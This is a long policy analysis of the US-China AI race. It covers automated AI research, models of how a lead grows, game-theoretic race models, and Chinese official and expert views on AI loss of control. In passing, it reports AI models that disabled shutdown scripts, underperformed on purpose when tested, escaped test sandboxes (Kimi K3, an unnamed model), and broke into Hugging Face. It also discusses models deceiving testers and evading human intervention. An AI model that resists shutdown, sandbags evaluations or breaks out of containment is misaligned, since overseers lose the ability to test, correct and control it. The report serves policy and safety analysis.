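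That is a large revision to base on one company, especially when the underlying estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. But people inside the labs have seen more evidence, and some of them expect something similar. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the OpenAI scientist Pachocki cites internal results for his "strong expectation" that the present speed could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also calls for slowdowns, so he is unlikely to be saying this just to promote OpenAI.

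In their November essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more doubtful about where this leads. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. METR's useless AI-designed evaluations fit this pattern, and Pachocki agrees that current methods mostly improve what is easy to measure.

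The disagreement is partly about what kind of task AI research is. Much of it involves improving something measurable, such as loss or training speed, and agents can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. A lab could make a lot of progress this way without good research taste, but the method would be less useful for finding the next idea as important as reasoning models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. If so, a country could be far ahead in its labs but only slightly ahead in its hospitals, factories and armed forces.

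### A lead that grows while the lag stays the same

A small model shows what a faster leader could do to a national lead. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Let g be the gap between leader and follower, measured in months of progress at the old pace, before automation sped things up. It changes each month by

g' = a − d·g

Here a is how much more progress the leader makes from its own work than the follower makes from its own, and d is the rate at which the leader's advances spread. A follower that is further behind has more to pick up. The gap stops changing when the two terms balance, at g = a/d.

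Suppose the leader makes one month of progress per month and the follower would make 0.4 on its own, so a = 0.6. If diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, d = 0.1 and the gap settles at six months, which is within the range most testers have found for China.

Suppose automated research triples the leader's pace to 3 and raises the follower's own pace to 1. The excess a rises to 2, and the gap settles at 20 months of progress at the old pace. The leader now covers that distance in 20/3, or about 6.7, calendar months. An analyst who measured the gap in calendar months would report that the follower had slipped by about three weeks, although the gap in progress had more than tripled. If the old pace is the 14 points a year that Epoch measured, the gap would have grown from 7 points to 23.

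The path to that point is even more misleading:

| Months after the speed-up | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | Time lag, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| 24 | 18.7 | 6.2 |
| Eventually | 20.0 | 6.7 |

For the first few months, the follower's lag in time shrinks, and journalists would report that it was catching up, even though the gap in capability is widening. The lag shrinks because the follower has sped up but is still passing through levels that the leader reached slowly, before the speed-up.

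The results depend heavily on the spread, d. If the leader kept its best models to itself and d fell to 0.05, the gap would settle at 40 and the lag at about 13 months. If AI agents made it easier to reproduce a rival's methods and d rose to 0.2, the gap would settle at 10 and the lag would fall to just over three months. If the leader's pace kept rising, as it does in the growth equation when r is above 1, the gap would not settle.

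A policymaker should therefore look at the gap in points as well as the lag in months, because a six-month lag could separate two similar models or two different generations of models. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also point out that physical experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow the use of new technologies, however quickly AI improved.

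### Automated research in Chinese labs

Outsiders know much less about automated research in China than at American companies. Chan and colleagues take their figures on automation inside companies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Z.ai used agents to build training environments for GLM-5.3, so at least one Chinese lab has automated part of its AI research, but its account does not show how much faster that research became.

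Cost need not keep Chinese labs out of automated AI research. If Moonshot's roughly 300 employees each used $600 of tokens a day, like OpenAI's median researcher, they would spend about $45 million a year at American list prices. That is less than a third of the value of the chip deal Moonshot dropped in November, and Chinese models are usually cheaper to run. Having so few chips would make it harder for Chinese labs to test their agents' ideas. The agents may also be weaker at research, because Chinese models have trailed most on unpublished programming tasks and tasks with many steps, which resemble research more than routine office work does.

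Automation could help China in particular by writing code for Huawei's chips. AI chips rely on small programs called kernels to carry out operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers have spent many years tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips, and far fewer people know how to write good ones for Huawei's. The job suits AI agents because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes. *AscendKernelGen* (2026) found that general-purpose language models almost always failed to write complex kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, while a model trained specifically for this did far better.

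Better kernels would get more out of each Huawei chip and might prevent failures like DeepSeek's with R2. But they would not produce more high-bandwidth memory, which is the tighter limit on Huawei's output. In the model above, they would raise the follower's own pace without bringing it close to the leader's.

### The models that nobody outside can see

A lab that automates its research uses its best model internally first and may have good reasons not to sell it. The speed of its research then depends on a model that public scores do not cover. IFP warns that faster automation could widen the gap between the models labs use internally and the ones they release.

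Outsiders also learn late how far a company has automated its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months.

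The secrecy is partly deliberate. Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a Chinese lab would have the same reason to keep quiet. American officials know even less about unreleased Chinese models than METR knows about Anthropic's, and Chinese officials have the same difficulty with unreleased American models. Each government could misjudge the gap by several months of progress without any public test showing the error.

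OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish loss curves for their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but says that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with his own company's curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He cautions that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI also measured its loss on private code that other labs do not have, so a Chinese lab that published its own curve could show how fast it was improving, but not how far behind it was.

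## Why a race can raise the danger for both sides

In an early mathematical model of an AI race, the kind of openness OpenAI showed about its loss figures can make a disaster more likely, because a developer that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take less care over safety. In later models, openness reduces the danger under some conditions. These models also help to explain when two rivals would both slow down if each trusted the other, and when at least one would race regardless.

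### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

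A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability a team can have, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

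In the simplest case, n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

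s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean more danger. The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
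| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so only the comparisons between cells mean much. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

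### What rivals learn from each other

In every row of the table, teams that know nothing are the safest. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". They thought AI researchers at the time were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs in 2026 know far more about their own progress, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Openness has a smaller effect there, and in the bottom row it lowers the risk, because a weak team that can see it is well ahead has no need to cut corners.

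The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then in a race between two states

P(state 1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is what they call decisiveness. With m = 2, a lead of 0.1 in k gives a 55% chance of winning. With m = 50, the same lead gives more than 99%, which is close to the original model.

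When states learn how far apart they are in a race, they compete less if the gap is large but cut back sharply on safety if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of where each side stands is safer than private knowledge, unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

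So far, a lead of a few months in AI has not given the United States or China a decisive advantage over the other, and this favours openness. If automated research let a small lead grow into an overwhelming one, winning the race would matter much more and the same openness could be dangerous. That is an argument for the two countries to exchange information early.

A government may also want to know whether its rival has stopped racing, not just how capable the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each decide when to stop for good, and notes that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting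 for the other to stop. At middling levels of trust, more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, and make one possible again only once news travels fast enough. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Safety warnings can also reveal progress. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said the model had found serious flaws in widely used software. This alerted defenders to the need for patches, but it also let competitors know that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can prove a danger only by issuing a warning that may reveal its progress to a rival. In Ding's model, the labs furthest ahead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if the rival speeds up.

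Ding has no evidence that the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting a project on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so labs do react to signs of a rival's progress.

Warnings can still be worthwhile. If a lab gains from warning others only by lowering the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when that protection outweighs the added risk from a faster rival. But paying labs to report can encourage warnings that speed up the race more than they help defenders. In the model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes each public warning less likely to speed up the race.

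### When each side would pace if it trusted the other

Beliefs about the danger also affect whether rivals race. Suppose two countries each choose to pace or to race. If both pace, each gets 3. A country that races has a probability p of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If it races alone and avoids disaster, it gets 4 and the other country gets 1. If both race and neither causes a disaster, each gets 2.

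A country that races while the other paces gets 4 × (1 − p) on average. This is better than pacing, which would get it 3, only if p is below 25%. If both race, both must avoid disaster, so each gets 2 × (1 − p)² on average.

| Chance p that a racer causes disaster | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races | Both race | When pacing is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.62 | Never |
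| 30% | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.98 | If the rival is at least 58% likely to pace |
| 40% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | If the rival is at least 17% likely to pace |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | Always |

At 10%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets 1.62 instead of the 3 it would get if both paced. A promise to pace offers little assurance here, because each side would gain by breaking it.

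Between 25% and 50%, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each country now wants to do what the other does, whether that is pacing or racing, so the main obstacle to pacing is doubt about the other's choice. A country needs less trust to pace as the danger rises. At 26% it would need to be about 90% sure that its rival will pace, but at 40% only 17% sure. Above 50%, pacing is better even if the rival races, because joining the race adds too much risk.

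Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three ranges in a more detailed model, where firms can change speed at any time and safety research advances steadily. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because firms give up less growth while they wait for it. Hidden internal models make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

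Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Some executives talk as if it were a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too, and he said "I think so". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers didn't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do if its rivals really stopped.

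The stag hunt view has a stronger argument behind it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. People who want to win that race usually assume the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But building a system that powerful could also provoke a war, and the system could escape its makers' control or give whoever runs it the means to overthrow their own government. A state that took all this seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

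Their own example shows how a government could still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, building it themselves is the smaller risk. In the payoff example, treating defeat as equal to disaster raises the trust needed at p = 40% from 17% to about 55%.

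The 25% threshold comes from the chosen payoffs and is not an estimate for real AI. If racing alone and succeeding were worth 12, racing would remain tempting until p reached 75%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to see the prize as roughly that large. He said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone with that view would want to stop only if they thought racing was extremely dangerous.

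People also disagree about p. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told followers that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. Neither figure is quite the same quantity as p, but if p were 15%, racing would still be tempting in the example.

The two sides can also disagree about p. If Washington thinks it is 10% and Beijing thinks it is 40%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing, expecting this, will race too, because 0.72 is better than 0.6. Both countries then run a risk that Beijing puts at 40%. Convincing only the more worried side achieves nothing, so evidence of danger is most useful if both governments believe it.

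### The case for a large lead

In the race model with open information, the gap between the leader and the runner-up determines how careful the leader can be. Call their difference in capability ∆. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − ∆. Winning that way is worth s − ∆, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when

s = ∆ / e

At full enmity, the leader can maintain only 10% safety with a lead of 0.1, but 80% with a lead of 0.8. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would have a reason to take less care to get ahead.

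This supports the view that a large American lead is safest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra months on safety when AI starts to improve itself. It can do this without trusting its rival or verifying a treaty, and can then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 468*, IFP's recommendations on automated research include extending the US lead to gain time, but also preparing options for international cooperation.

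This argument's greatest strength is that it works even if China refuses every agreement. But it requires the leader to use its lead to improve safety, and the leader may use it to get further ahead instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. The paper also objects that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

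Their October paper sets out three risks of racing. The first is that the United States might lose, and the second is war. The third is loss of control over AI, because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes that research harder to share.

A large lead could raise the risk of war. If China believed the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage, it might steal the technology, sabotage the project, or attack before the project was finished. According to Katzke and Futerman, the leading country can avoid this danger only if its rival does not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can still win. A large, openly declared lead makes all three unlikely.

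Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting a pre-emptive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and either country seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. A cyberattack would be less drastic but might not work. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. Espionage could happen without such rapid improvement and, if successful, could make a lead short-lived.

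Disagreement about who is ahead adds to the danger, because in a crisis over Taiwan both governments could believe that AI gave them an advantage. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, which inspectors can count, and analysts disagree about how far behind China is.

The danger also depends on how hostile the rivals are. If tighter chip controls doubled the American lead but also doubled China's hostility, the ratio of lead to enmity (∆/e) would stay the same, and the leader would have no more room for caution than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experimental result consistent with this.

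A leader could also use its advantage to negotiate restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), that work finds that the leader has a reason to offer such a deal if its lead is not too small. A moderate lead might therefore be more useful for bargaining than a tie or an attempt at dominance.

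### Two races at once

Bessent argues that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing each other to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The race between countries and the race between companies intensify each other, but governments compete for security and influence, while companies compete for customers, investors and researchers.

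The difference matters for using a lead to work on safety. In the formula, ∆ is the distance to the nearest rival, which for a leading American lab is another American lab. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their newest flagships within about ten days of each other in November. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese lab could. The United States can therefore be well ahead of China while none of its labs feels it has time to slow down.

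An agreement with China would leave this commercial pressure in place unless it also bound the American companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, saying "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from stopping alone. Axios estimates roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors would resist a slowdown even if Beijing agreed to one. Companies also have domestic reasons to resist oversight. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

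Washington could slow all American labs at once by law, without China's agreement. That would address the race between companies but reduce the US lead over China, which is why Bessent's objection carries weight. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, and say that much of the lobbying that promotes this idea comes from the American technology industry. If they are right, the United States can slow its own companies more than Bessent thinks, but if he is right, a domestic limit would need a matching Chinese one.

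Beijing would have the same problem at home, where Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance compete for users and scarce chips. Each government would have to restrain companies that want to beat both domestic and foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh note that some American critics also worry that limits on development would mainly protect the companies already in front. Every company below the top would have a reason to oppose a limit that froze the current ranking, even if the two governments had agreed to it.

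## How Chinese officials, researchers and companies see the risk

The US and China can coordinate the pace of AI development only if both take the danger seriously. Chinese leaders, regulators and scientists have warned that AI could escape human control, and their warnings became more specific in 2026. But the Chinese government also wants AI used throughout the economy, and it suspects that American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. Several Chinese labs also want to build AI that improves itself.

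### Xi's speech and the AI Plus plan

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries need laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control". He also spoke of refining "measures to forestall loss of control", a line quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

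Control was only one of Xi's four main points, alongside growth, cultural diversity and help for developing countries. In the passage on control, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls.

Beijing's main AI policy is AI Plus, a plan to use AI in manufacturing, scientific research and most other parts of the economy. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article by Yang Jianlei in the Communist Party journal 红旗文稿, quotes the new five-year plan's promise to deepen and extend the policy. Yang writes that people want AI to extend human abilities, not to become a separate "mind", and that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang thinks China should rely on its electricity supply, factories and data, and give up the Western habit of simply piling up compute.

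Beijing's interest in safety may depend on how far behind it feels. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says the Party tends to promote growth when it feels technologically weak and tighten control when it feels strong. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group similarly told DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that they are near the frontier. If so, an American policy of widening the lead could make China less willing to discuss safety. The pattern is not strict, though, because Chinese regulators first described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1 made China look like a close rival.

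### What the rules require

That scenario appeared in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, written under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The regulator has published a new version every September since. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the wording changed.

| Date | Document | What it contains on loss of control |
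|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines for AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
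| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate; models may deceive testers and hide their abilities |

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is much more concrete than the first version. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and a model that broke out of its test environment to raise its score and entered a real outside system. The last case closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chinese regulators seem to have learned from the American accident within two months.

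The committee asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control, and says this calls for vigilance. It also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". Its list of safety risks includes countries using export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software, so the US and Chinese governments could agree to discuss "AI safety" but bring very different agendas.

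The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a state research institute described three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, admitted in the same report that regular expert testing of models' safeguards is still missing.

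China requires companies to test consumer AI products before release. *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes this rule as stronger than any American requirement but roughly equal to what the leading American companies do voluntarily. The rule does not cover models that labs use only internally, which is a serious gap for automated AI research.

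### What "loss of control" can mean

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), has no settled definition in AI. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds that Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what the writer thinks control requires. "Controllable", or *kekong* (可控), has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years, and Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

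| What goes wrong | Where it appears | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions, or its mistakes spread | "Operational loss of control" in the May 2026 guidelines | Access limits, activity logs, a way to stop the agent |
| A system resists correction or seeks power | The scenario in Framework 1.0 | Tests for deception, limits on self-improvement |
| People hand their judgement over to machines | A Party theory journal essay the day before Xi's speech | Rules on which decisions people must make |
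| The state cannot control the technology | "Controllable" in older policy writing | Chinese chips and software, content rules |

American safety researchers mostly worry about the problem in the second row. Arcesati wrote in July that it was not yet clear whether China's leaders shared that worry. Framework 3.0 is some evidence that they do, since it covers models that hide their abilities from testers, a standard example of the problem. But a standards committee wrote it, and Xi may not share the committee's view.

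Both governments could therefore promise to keep AI research under human control and mean different things. An American negotiator might mean that people must understand each new model before it helps to build the next. A Chinese official thinking of the May guidelines might mean that a person must have the final say. A manager who approved a new model that no engineer had examined would meet the Chinese official's standard but not the American negotiator's.

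The strongest official warning appeared in mid-November in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article on the journal's website, contains the same warning. According to the article, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

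Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. According to the same post, some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the essay does not ask anyone to slow down. In the website's version, the warning is one sentence among passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and unequal access to AI. The warning shows that the Party allows people to discuss extinction in its own publications, which falls short of a policy.

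### Scientists and institutes

Several senior Chinese scientists use "loss of control" to mean the same thing as their American colleagues do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, collected these examples, so they are not a balanced sample.

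Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. It was launched in February 2025 as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2025). Foreigners looking for a Chinese expert who shares their fears therefore tend to meet the same few people, though these people are well connected. In a July interview with the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, Xue called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly, but said that AI might enter a cycle of self-improvement with no human engineers involved, and called this "a stage that must be avoided".

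Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed a similar limit in November. According to 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), he would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and let it plan but not rewrite its final goals. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but he thinks that even without consciousness, an agent will treat human intervention as an obstacle if it gives its goal more weight than its constraints. He blames reinforcement learning for rewarding results over proper procedure. Many American researchers would accept most of that argument. Fang's limit would also prohibit a fully closed research loop, although human approval would be a weak safeguard if the people giving it did not understand the new model.

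Others share the worry but reject a pause. Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre of China's industry ministry, argues that outside safeguards will fail because an attacker needs to find only one path that the defenders missed. He therefore wants general AI only if people can observe, trace and restrain what it does (范, 2026, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*). He thinks people chasing benchmarks and people calling for a pause are both arguing about how much capability to allow, when they should first ask whether anyone can govern it.

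Zheng Youde, writing in September for the business outlet Yicai, separates what models have done in tests from how likely they are to do it in ordinary use, and both from what governments should do about it. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in justifies serious study and joint work on testing, but not a general halt. He also finds it odd that American companies warn of disaster while they keep building stronger models. That doesn't prove they are spreading panic deliberately, he writes, but they may be using safety talk to strengthen their position. Beijing has been blunter and dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

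Institutes that advise on foreign policy tend to present loss of control as one shared risk among many. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua security centre lists it next to hallucinations in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) and suggests that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers". His colleague Xiao reports in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts have covered loss of control and the meaning of terms, but she singles out cyberattacks and biology. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) treats the unexpected failure of frontier models as a shared interest, along with autonomous weapons and misuse by terrorists or criminals.

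Small surveys suggest that worry about AI's effect on jobs is growing too. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports surveys in which Sheehan asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks over the coming decade. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024, but much higher by early 2026. Sheehan describes the surveys as closer to focus groups than to polls.

### What the companies do

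Chinese companies know that their agents can misbehave. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it, according to The Straits Times.

The companies' safety practices before release look uneven. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it, while Z.ai began selling GLM-5.4 before publishing any test results. Neither example shows how these companies handle models they use only internally.

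Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that Americans talk about. He said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the level where they would feel them too. This argument is worrying because a lab that waits until it feels the danger may find out too late. Huawei also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells the chips that faster development would need.

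Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) and security. This could work for published methods. But American labs keep some of their safety evidence secret, and a Chinese lab would still have to check that a method worked on its own model.

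### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders now care about AI more than any other technology, but value it for helping a huge range of industries. He said Americans judge every development by whether it brings general AI closer, while China's leaders look at new evidence without assuming it points to general AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. According to Cognitive Revolution, China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington allowed their sale, which would be strange in an all-out race.

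The government's refusal of foreign chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that wanted to win a long race might turn them down to build up its own chipmakers. Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips abroad suggests that the labs did not share the government's restraint.

The labs' stated aims support a different reading. Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier on this, points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name general AI as their goal. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting in which Liang committed himself to building it. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI.

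In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Its goal is close to the stage that Xue had said two months earlier must be avoided.

Ambitious goals help a company attract investors and researchers, so they don't show how many chips it uses for self-improvement. An early Chinese lead in self-improvement would also be surprising, given how long ByteDance's founder reportedly thinks catching up may take. A company can also believe in general AI without expecting superintelligence, and jacquesthibs has the impression that many Chinese companies hold this view. Such a company might see automated research as a way to save on salaries and overlook the danger of losing control.

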